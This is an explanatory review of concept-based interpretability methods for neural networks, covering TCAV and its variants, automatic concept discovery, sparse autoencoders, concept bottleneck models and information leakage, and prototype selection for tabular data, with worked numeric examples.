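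The mismatch can reverse a conclusion about a concept's influence. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. Linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer, so poor CAVs are not an obvious explanation. Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement between layers by taking the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random baseline, subtracting 0.5, and doubling the absolute value. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.6 if four out of five do, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, but 14 per cent of the concept–class pairs scored 0.5 or less.

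A CAV can also be entangled with other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained one model on images where every colour, shape and texture combined freely, and another on images where triangles were the only red shapes. They compared CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the second model, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar than in the first, and "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not mention colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the model classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. But every red shape in its training images was a triangle, so the model could have used red as extra evidence for a triangle and still classified them all correctly. Either way, the score can't separate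 the influence of red from that of triangles.

The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the probe images. In a convolutional network, a CAV contains a vector for each cell of the image grid, and the length of each vector shows how much that cell can contribute to the TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. When the probe images had stripes only on the right, the norms were large on the right and near zero elsewhere, so the CAV represented "stripes on the right". This dependence can be useful because it can reveal that a model is sensitive to position. It did so for the class "striped triangles on the left", where CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often did not differ from the baseline.

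Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking whether the similarities between related CAVs make sense, and mapping the spatial norms. They tried this on a model that detects melanoma, using CAVs for clinical features that experts had labelled. With random images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers detected these features with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. Using images that lacked the feature instead raised accuracy to 60 to 75 per cent. Many TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

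But with the "absent" images as counterexamples, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", its opposite. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both had been trained against the same images. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. Without the similarity check, the agreement across layers would have looked like good evidence that the model reasons as doctors do. A TCAV result also depends on the choice of concept images, so it describes a model together with a probe dataset.

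### Cheaper CAVs

Checking several layers, each with hundreds of CAVs, takes a lot of computing time. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses averages in place of the linear classifier. It subtracts the mean activations of all the images from those of the concept images, then scales the result to a length of one. If the concept images average (4, 2) and an equal number of random images average (1, −2), the overall mean is (2.5, 0). Subtracting that from (4, 2) gives (1.5, 2), which scales to (0.6, 0.8), the CAV from the zebra example.

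This gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical method, if both sets of activations follow bell-shaped distributions that spread equally in all directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that, under the same assumptions, it should also agree with the support vector machine, the linear classifier they use as the established method, in layers with far more activations than images. Real activations are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly, so the measured agreement matters more. For ResNet-50, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was 0.84. The new CAVs also separated concept images from random ones slightly better, with 89 per cent accuracy compared with 87.

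Computing a CAV for ResNet-50 took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 135 seconds for the older method. At these rates, 500 CAVs would take about nine minutes instead of nearly nineteen hours. Schmalwasser and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 46.4 times on average and 63.6 times at most, but their ResNet-50 averages differ by a factor of about 120.

FastCAV's vectors also vary less when the random images change, with an average pairwise similarity of 0.82 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.40. This is partly because the concept images stay the same and only the overall mean moves. The added stability doesn't keep other concepts out of the CAV. If most of the striped photographs show fabric, their mean includes whatever the network encodes about fabric. Schmalwasser and colleagues leave consistency across layers, entanglement and dependence on position to future work.

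The reduced computation makes new analyses practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts through the training of a ResNet-50, computing CAVs against 100 sets of random images after every pass through the data. They ranked the concepts by how early and how well the network learned to separate them from random images. "Wave" ranked first in the first block of layers but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

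### Letting an algorithm propose the concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes a set of images from one class, 50 in the paper's experiments, and divides each image into segments of similar colour and texture. It does this at three levels, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. It then enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the network's activations at one layer, and clusters segments with similar activations. After removing outliers, ACE treats each remaining cluster as a candidate concept. TCAV then uses the segments in each cluster as concept images and scores the concept's importance.

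For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. An analyst might not have thought to test for jerseys. The user's choices still affect which concepts appear, though. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which builds ACE into an interactive tool, uses the same segment sizes as Ghorbani and colleagues but a different layer, and sorts the segments into 10 clusters by default. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters, according to a later comparison by Grobrügge and colleagues.

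ACE also assigns each segment to a single cluster, although a patch of striped fabric could belong to both "striped" and "fabric". The network was trained on full photographs, but ACE gives it stretched cut-outs surrounded by a plain colour, so the activations may partly reflect the stretching and the colour.

### Factorising the activations

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems. From the images, it takes rectangular crops, which need no filler colour, and describes each crop as a mixture of concepts. It selects images that the model assigned to the class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the model rather than the labels.

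CRAFT puts the activations of all the crops into a matrix A, with one row per crop and one column per activation. It then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

This is the squared difference between the original activations and their reconstruction. Each column of W is a direction in the activations, so it serves as a CAV. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept in a crop. Neither matrix can have negative entries, hence the name non-negative matrix factorisation. For example, one concept for the class "chain saw" might have the activations (2, 1, 0) and look like the engine, and another might have (0, 0, 3) and look like the blade. A crop with activations (4, 2, 3) is then twice the engine concept plus the blade concept. Because concepts can only be added, a crop can never be "engine minus blade", which would be hard to show in a picture.

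To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT multiplies each one's amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It measures a concept's importance by its total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the class score that comes from changing that concept, including its interactions with others. Suppose the engine adds up to 3 points to the score and the blade up to 1, independently. Variance grows with the square of the effect, so their indices are 9/10 and 1/10. The indices would be the same if the blade lowered the score by up to 1 point. Unlike a TCAV score, which reflects only the direction of a concept's influence, a Sobol index therefore measures only its strength.

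Late layers tend to merge concepts that earlier layers keep apart. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. The benefit of this step was modest at best when Fel and colleagues asked 73 volunteers to find the intruder among five crops. For the 37 without machine-learning expertise, accuracy rose from 61 per cent with the original concepts to 67 per cent with the sub-concepts. For the 36 experts, it rose from 70 to 75 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

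CRAFT can also trace a concept back to the pixels that triggered it. One network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT marked the ground as "dirt" and the astronaut's legs as "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. People chose these names by looking at the crops, and a different viewer might have written "white fabric".

### Sparse autoencoders

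Sparse autoencoders are a more recent form of the same idea. They also rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions, but they use a small neural network to find the amounts. An encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of non-negative amounts z, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies z by the dictionary D. In the basic version, training minimises

‖a − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts in z)

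The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total amount of the dictionary's directions used. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 units of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the amounts sum to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the third direction alone.

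This dictionary has three directions for a space with two dimensions. Sparse autoencoders often have far more directions than the layer has activations, while CRAFT uses far fewer. The larger dictionary makes sense if networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition, and Schmalwasser and colleagues describe evidence for it from a network trained on synthetic data. A sparse autoencoder also usually learns one dictionary from images of many classes, whereas Fel and colleagues fit CRAFT separately for each class they explain.

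To check whether the model uses a direction, an analyst can set its amount to zero, rebuild the activations and see whether the class score changes, much as CRAFT does with its random numbers. The analyst still has to name the direction by looking at the images that activate it most. Several dictionaries may rebuild the activations equally well, so the one learned in training doesn't necessarily contain the concepts the model uses.

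### Concepts with several dimensions

All of these methods represent a concept as a single direction. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) lets a concept span several directions, so examples of it can differ in more than one way. It groups activations into clusters that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, then keeps the main directions of each cluster. An extra component captures whatever the concepts don't cover.

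If only a linear step follows the layer, the class score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Suppose a layer has four activations, (2, 1, 3, 1), with weights of (1, 2, 1, −1) for the class. One concept covers the first two activations, another covers the third, and the fourth is left over. The first concept contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, the second contributes 3, and the remainder contributes −1, which gives a class score of 6. The sum is always exact because the remainder makes up any difference, so the useful information is the size of the remainder.

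MCD displays its concepts as blocky heatmaps, which can be hard to read. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presented a variant, HU-MCD, that starts from better outlines, drawn by the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts in almost any image. Where ACE surrounds a segment with a plain colour, HU-MCD passes the outline through the model being explained along with the image, and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. The first layer is exempt, so the model still receives a thin band around each segment, without which a tyre, for example, could lose its shape. HU-MCD then clusters the segments and scores the concepts in the same way as MCD. One of its concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, a sign that the model may partly rely on people holding the frogs.

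Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, along with five concepts from the same class, each illustrated with typical examples. Participants selected up to three concepts they thought the region belonged to, or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

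| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Recognised and described uniquely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but often couldn't tell them apart, because concepts for the same class looked alike. ACE's result contrasts with Ghorbani and colleagues' own study, in which 30 people found the intruder among its concepts 99 per cent of the time. Spotting one odd image is much easier than choosing between several concepts from the same class, and choosing is closer to what a user has to do when reading an explanation.

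HU-MCD's lead is large enough to take seriously, although the study covered only ten classes and excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent. The result shows that people can tell the concepts apart but doesn't establish whether the model does. Grobrügge and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the Segment Anything Model, because it was trained on human-annotated outlines.

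## Models that predict concepts first

Post-hoc methods can only find concepts that a network has learned. Developers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead choose the concepts in advance, train the network to predict them, and have it choose a label using only those predictions. When Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on CUB in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, CBMs got 3 per cent of the concept values wrong. A linear classifier trained to predict the concepts from an ordinary network's activations, much as in TCAV, got 9 per cent wrong.

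A CBM consists of a concept encoder g and a label predictor f. The encoder turns an image x into a list of concept values, and the label predictor turns that list into the label:

y = f(g(x))

The encoder is a deep network, but the label predictor is often a single linear layer, so a user can see how much each concept added to the score. The concept values form the "bottleneck", because the label predictor has no other access to the image. By 2026 there were enough variants for Knab and colleagues to survey. One variant, TabCBM, works on tables.

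### Correcting a concept

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small CBM that tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six concepts. An invented version with only two of them might compute

score = 2.0 × striped chest − 1.5 × warm eyebrow + 0.2

where a positive score means "Savannah". Suppose the encoder misses the stripes on a Savannah sparrow and detects a warm-coloured eyebrow. The score is 0 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −1.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this to a probability of 0.21, so the model answers "Le Conte's". A user who can see the stripes changes that value from 0 to 1. The score rises to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67, and the label flips to "Savannah".

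This correction is called an intervention. It also lets users ask what-if questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur. The answer describes how the model's prediction would change, not what would happen to the knee. Koh and colleagues stress that a concept can help predict a label without causing it.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested interventions on knee x-rays, which the model graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis using ten concepts that radiologists had rated. Replacing two predicted values with the radiologists' own cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the interventions corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after several such groups were corrected. The corrections in both tests came from the datasets' labels.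 Real users make mistakes, so only experiments with participants can show whether people benefit.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values and never sees the encoder's output until the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its predictions, including the wrong ones. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

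label loss + λ × concept loss

where a small λ gives priority to the label. Koh and colleagues compared all three with an ordinary network.

| Training | Species error (CUB) | Concept error (CUB) | Grade error (knees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by between 2 and 7 points. Joint training looks like the best choice when users don't intervene. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee task, correcting concepts slightly increased the error.

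Another problem with joint training on CUB was that the label predictor received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "yes". Koh and colleagues used a value near the top of the range seen in training. Switching to probabilities made interventions work better but raised the species error from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

### Leakage

A corrected value can make a prediction worse because concept values are usually not plain yes-or-no answers. A number between 0 and 1 has room for information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose species A and species B both have striped chests, but the encoder has learned to output 0.80 for A's stripes and 0.99 for B's. A user would read both as "yes", and both count as correct when researchers measure concept accuracy. The label predictor can still use the difference, for instance by computing

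score for B = 20 × (striped chest − 0.9)

A photograph of A then scores −2, which gives a 12 per cent probability of B, and a photograph of B scores 1.8, which gives 86 per cent. The model separates the species almost perfectly, but it displays the same explanation, "striped chest", for both.

That explanation is misleading, since stripes can't distinguish two striped species. Interventions also become unreliable. If a user looks at species A, confirms that its chest is striped and sets the value to 1, the score becomes 2 and the probability of B rises to 88 per cent, so the label changes from correct to wrong.

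*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept value contains more information about the label than the true value does. In the example, the true value is 1 for both species, so it contains no information about which species is shown, while the predicted value identifies the species completely. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a predicted concept value contains more information about another concept than the true value does, as when the predicted value for "striped chest" also reveals the colour of the wing.

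Mutual information is hard to calculate for continuous values, so researchers use substitutes. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They train one simple classifier to predict the label from the first concept's true value and another to predict it from that concept's predicted value, then repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on. If the classifiers trained on predicted values do better, those values must contain information about the label that the true values lack.

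The leakage score is the average advantage divided by the largest average advantage possible, with negative advantages counted as zero. With two concepts, suppose the classifiers score 0.2 and then 0.8 out of 1 with true values, and 0.6 and then 0.8 with predicted ones. The advantages are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. The largest possible average is 0.5, so the leakage score is 0.4. Errors in the predicted values can hide leakage by lowering the scores of the classifiers that use them.

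Failed interventions are another warning sign. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that on SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, correcting concepts increased the average error of models trained sequentially or jointly, whichever method was used to choose the concepts. The paper suggests leakage as a possible cause. Interventions generally worked best on models trained independently.

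### Remove it or control it?

Independent training is a partial remedy, because the label predictor can't learn to exploit encoder scores it isn't trained on. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 goes further by erasing the difference between 0.80 and 0.99. But a rounded value can still reflect the species more than the chest.

Other designs keep the extra information separate from the concepts. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds a second set of values without names, and the final score is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and these unnamed values. A training penalty keeps the prediction from the concepts alone close to the full prediction. Users can then see how much information the concepts leave out, but not what that information is.

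In a position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck can't make up for what they lack. A model whose list omits "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga defends only "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra values hold all the label information that is in the image but not in the concepts. The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept sits in the part of the model that an intervention replaces. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures the label error after every concept has been replaced with its true value.

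The main test used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed values alongside those 22 concepts reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained CBM. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the CBM, and interventions improved its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the CBM did (4.5). Without the added loss, they shared only 2.0. The paper concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

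Both models rank the named concepts similarly, as the overlap shows, but 500 small weights can outweigh five large ones. The unnamed values must matter a great deal, because after several corrections the leaky model was more accurate than the strict one with all 22 concepts corrected. A user who reads the top five concepts gets nearly the same explanation from both models, although the leaky one also relies heavily on the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that experts also explain their reasoning only partially, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than the same explanation of an inaccurate one. That is reasonable as long as users know that the explanation is partial.

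The claim about interventions has held up less well. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The added loss also covers only the case where the user has corrected every concept, but someone faced with 50 concepts will probably correct only a few.

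To test this, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the added loss, correcting all 50 slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues argue that a correction changes a concept but not the unnamed values, so the label predictor can receive a combination that did not occur in its training.

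A second proposed loss penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. If correcting one more concept raises the label loss from 0.50 to 0.53, the penalty is 0.03, and if the label loss falls, the penalty is zero. With this loss, harmful corrections were still common, but most of the remaining harm was tiny. The share of correction orders containing one fell to 51.4 per cent, and the average worst increase in label loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

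### Concept labels that describe the species

Koh and colleagues set the usual concept labels for CUB by majority vote within each species, so a CBM trained on them receives species information from the start. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that each species' set of labels fully identifies it. When a bird's belly is hidden, the encoder can only report the expected colour by recognising the species, or something close to it. A CBM is supposed to infer the species from the concepts, so this reverses the intended order, and part of the model's low concept error comes from doing so.

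Koh and colleagues acknowledge that birds of one species can also differ by sex and age. If most photographs of scarlet tanagers show the red male, the vote labels the yellowish female red too. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues used this information only to simulate interventions, not in training.

The simulated interventions have the same weakness. The simulated "user" looks up the typical value for the species, so each correction also gives the model a clue to the species. Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic for this reason. The formal definition of leakage doesn't detect this problem, because it compares predicted values with labels that already contain the species information. The knee x-rays are better evidence, since two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. Verghese and colleagues avoided the problem on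 CUB by using the labels for individual photographs.

### Concepts from vision-language models

Most datasets have no concept labels, and labelling every photograph separately is expensive. Developers have therefore turned to vision-language models, which are networks trained on images together with text. Developers usually start by asking a language model such as ChatGPT which visible features would help identify each class. A vision-language model then checks the training photographs for those features.

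Label-free CBMs use CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in one space so that a photograph lies close to a phrase that describes it. For each concept, such as "striped chest", the encoder learns to reproduce CLIP's similarity between the photograph and the phrase. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. These detections provide yes-or-no labels for each concept, and the boxes help to filter out poor detections. Developers can also train the encoder on the contents of the boxes alone, so that it relies less on the background. Both methods then fit a linear label predictor with few non-zero weights, which keeps the explanations short.

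Language models sometimes suggest features that are irrelevant or can't be seen in a photograph, and vision-language models make mistakes when detecting them. To isolate the second problem, Debole and colleagues gave label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and a similar method, LaBo, the same concept lists that human annotators had used. On three datasets, they found that the models' concept labels could differ considerably from the experts' and that models often predicted the right label from poor concepts. For instance, a model might correctly classify a celebrity as male because it wrongly detected a necktie. Label accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated. Most papers on these models mainly report label accuracy, which is therefore weak evidence that the models' explanations are true.

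A compromise is to have experts label a small share of the images. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) keep the vision-language model's space but ignore its predictions about individual concepts. For each concept, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the value for a new image from nearby labelled images. A labelled image's influence depends on exp(−distance²/(2ρ²)), where ρ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. With ρ = 1, an image at distance 1 has a factor of 0.61 and one at distance 3 has a factor of only 0.01. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps decide which concepts the experts should label next.

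Debole and colleagues report that their method predicts concepts more accurately than existing models based on vision-language models alone, even with expert labels for 1 per cent of the data. In a dataset the size of CUB, that would be about 118 photographs, fewer than one per species, so the method depends on different classes sharing concepts. It also can't recover a concept if the vision-language model places images with the concept and images without it in the same region of its embedding space.

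### Tying concepts to example images

Better labels still don't show what a trained encoder treats as "brown hair". *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining concepts with prototypes. Their model matches parts of an image to prototypes, reads the concepts off the prototypes, and predicts the label from the concepts.

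A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait. The model compares each part with every prototype, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights. For example, similarities of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Each prototype has its own probability for each concept. If the three prototypes have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 for "brown hair", their weighted average is 0.85. The model rounds this to "yes" before it predicts the label, which prevents the kind of leakage that depends on intermediate values.

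The prototypes form a table in which each row has a picture and a list of concepts. A user can check the rows for mismatches, such as a handwritten 1 listed as a 5. Two steps in training help ensure that the pictures accurately represent the prototypes. Halfway through, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, much as ProtoPNet does. The model also calculates each prototype's numbers from its picture, so the numbers can't contain information that the picture lacks.

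Users can correct the table itself. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model to recognise coloured digits using partly wrong concept labels. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. A change to the table affects every later image that matches the prototype, whereas an ordinary intervention corrects only one image.

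The model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary CBM on portraits of celebrities. It predicted 78.5 per cent of concepts correctly, compared with 81.3 per cent for the CBM, and 83.0 per cent of labels, compared with 84.0 per cent. On CUB, the two were about equally accurate. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more rows to check.

It is less certain that people can verify the concepts this way. Colamonaco and colleagues support the claim with example rows, not a user study. A picture of brown hair also shows the hair's length and style, so the user has to compare several prototypes to work out that only the colour matters. The CUB version is even harder to check because it treats the whole photograph as one part, so the prototype for "red belly" also shows the bird's head, its wings and the branch. If such a model were trained on species-level labels, it could get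 every concept right just by matching the species.

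## Prototypes and concepts for tabular data

A viewer can compare two photographs of birds at a glance but has to read two rows of a table cell by cell. Tables also lack the structure that helps image methods find parts. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so ProtoPNet can treat a square patch as a part. The columns of a loan table can be in any order, so their positions don't show which ones belong together. A table with 20 columns has 190 possible pairs of columns and 1,140 possible triples.

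Pixels all record brightness on the same scale, but a loan table mixes years, sums of money and categories such as occupation. Prototype methods need a measure of distance between rows, and any such measure implies how much a year of age counts relative to a unit of income.

Tabular models also often differ from image models. Karolczak and Stefanowski note that neural networks often do worse on tables than gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Tree models have no layers of activations in which to measure distances or look for concept directions.

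### Which applicant is nearest?

Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant who is 40 and earns 30,000, and the explanation should show the most similar earlier applicant. Candidate A is 41 and earns 36,000, and candidate B is 50 and earns 30,500. The usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column. If income is measured in thousands, A differs by 1 in age and 6 in income, and B by 10 and 0.5, so A is nearer. If income is measured in single units, the income differences become 6,000 for A and 500 for B, so B is nearer.

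| How the columns count | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 6.1 | 10.0 | A |
| Income in single units | 6,000 | 500 | B |
| Scaled, incomes widely spread | 0.41 | 0.83 | A |
| Scaled, incomes close together | 1.20 | 0.84 | B |

The standard remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. The last two rows of the table use a standard deviation of 12 years for age and either 15,000 or 5,000 for income. The units no longer matter, but the answer now depends on the other people in the dataset. Scaling also gives every column a similar influence, including columns the model ignores.

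Categorical columns need a different distance measure from numeric ones. The simplest assigns 0 if two occupations match and 1 if they don't, which makes a nurse as different from a teacher as from a waiter. The heterogeneous value difference metric, which Karolczak and Stefanowski mention as one of the more advanced options, compares the outcomes for each category. If 90 per cent of nurses, 88 per cent of teachers and 70 per cent of waiters repay their loans, the distance between nurse and teacher is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.03, and the distance between nurse and waiter is 0.28. For a numeric column, the metric divides the difference by four standard deviations, which makes numeric and categorical columns roughly comparable. Because it takes the outcomes from the data, the metric would count occupation even if the model didn't use it.

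Wide tables add a problem that none of these remedies solves. As the number of columns grows, the nearest and farthest rows end up at almost the same distance from any given row. If the columns are independent and similarly scaled, the spread of squared distances relative to their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of columns. A table with 400 columns therefore has about a tenth of the relative spread of a table with 4, and the "nearest" applicant may be barely nearer than the others.

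Another approach is to use the model to measure how similar two rows are. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) does this for random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the label. Each tree sends a row through a series of yes-or-no splits to an end point called a leaf. The similarity of two rows is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf.

In a hypothetical forest of four trees with one split each, three trees split on income (at 32,000, 33,000 and 40,000) and one on age (at 45). The applicant shares a leaf with B in all three income trees, which gives a similarity of 0.75. She shares a leaf with A in the age tree and the 40,000 tree, which gives 0.5. B is nearer because this forest relies mostly on income. Recording income in thousands would change the split points along with the values, so everyone would stay in the same leaves. Tan and colleagues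 add that the measure handles categories and missing values and is robust to outliers.

Leaf similarity better reflects which rows the model treats as alike, but the user can't see the leaves. If she sees the applicant and B side by side, she may assume that the model matched them on a column it never used. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) address this problem in *This part looks alike this* by marking the important features that a case and its prototype share.

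### Choosing exemplars with MMD-critic

A method for choosing exemplars has to pick a few rows to stand for thousands. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical cases alone are rarely enough, because people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both. It is named after the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far the prototypes as a group differ from the whole dataset:

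MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here the x's are the n rows, the z's are the m prototypes, and each sum runs over all pairs, including a row paired with itself. The kernel k is a similarity score, usually 1 for identical rows and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term does not depend on the prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many rows, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

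Suppose a table has three nearly identical young renters and two nearly identical older homeowners, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. MMD-critic greedily adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one that lowers MMD² most. It picks a renter first because that gives an MMD² of 0.32, compared with 0.72 for a homeowner. It then picks a homeowner because that reduces MMD² to 0.02, while a second renter would leave it at 0.32.

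Greedy selection can miss the best set. Under certain conditions, it reaches at least 63 per cent of the highest possible score, where the score is the first term of the formula minus MMD². Jitkrittum (2017), in slides about the paper, gives sufficient conditions for this, but they are very demanding. With 100 rows, the similarity between any two different rows has to be below about one millionth of a row's similarity to itself. With such a kernel, no two different applicants would count as similar. The method may still work well with ordinary kernels, but this guarantee would not be the reason.

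The criticisms are the rows where the prototypes represent the data least accurately. For each row, MMD-critic subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to all rows, and looks for large differences, positive or negative. Suppose another table contains ten renters, ten homeowners and one farmer, with one renter and one homeowner as prototypes, and similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The farmer scores 1/21 − 0, or about 0.05, and everyone else scores 10/21 − 1/2, or about −0.02, so the farmer is the first criticism. An additional term favours criticisms that differ from each other, so that similar rows don't fill the list.

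MMD-critic summarises data and doesn't require a model, so a criticism need not be a case that a model gets wrong. To explain a classifier with it, an analyst has to involve the model, for instance by summarising only the applicants whom the model rejects. If the kernel is based on ordinary distance, the choice of units also affects which applicants become prototypes.

The evidence that criticisms help people comes from a very small pilot with photographs of animals. Four men sorted new images into groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, after seeing different summaries of each group. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, and 55 per cent with the same number of random images. Each man answered 18 scored questions across four conditions, so the advantage from adding criticisms was about two answers in total across all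 four men. They were slower with criticisms, at 1.37 minutes per question compared with 1.04. Jitkrittum lists the number of participants among his questions about the paper.

### Weighted exemplars with ProtoDash

In the five-person table, MMD-critic's two prototypes count equally even though the renters outnumber the homeowners, which is why MMD² stops at 0.02. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight of zero or more. At each step, their algorithm adds the row j with the largest value of

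average similarity of j to all rows − Σ (weight of prototype i × similarity of j to i)

and then recalculates all the weights. A renter starts with 0.6 and a homeowner with 0.4, so a renter comes first and receives a weight of 0.6. The other renters now score 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while the homeowners still score 0.4. One of them becomes the second prototype, with a weight of 0.4, and the discrepancy falls to exactly zero. The weights also tell the reader how much of the table each exemplar stands for, although in general they don't have to sum to one.

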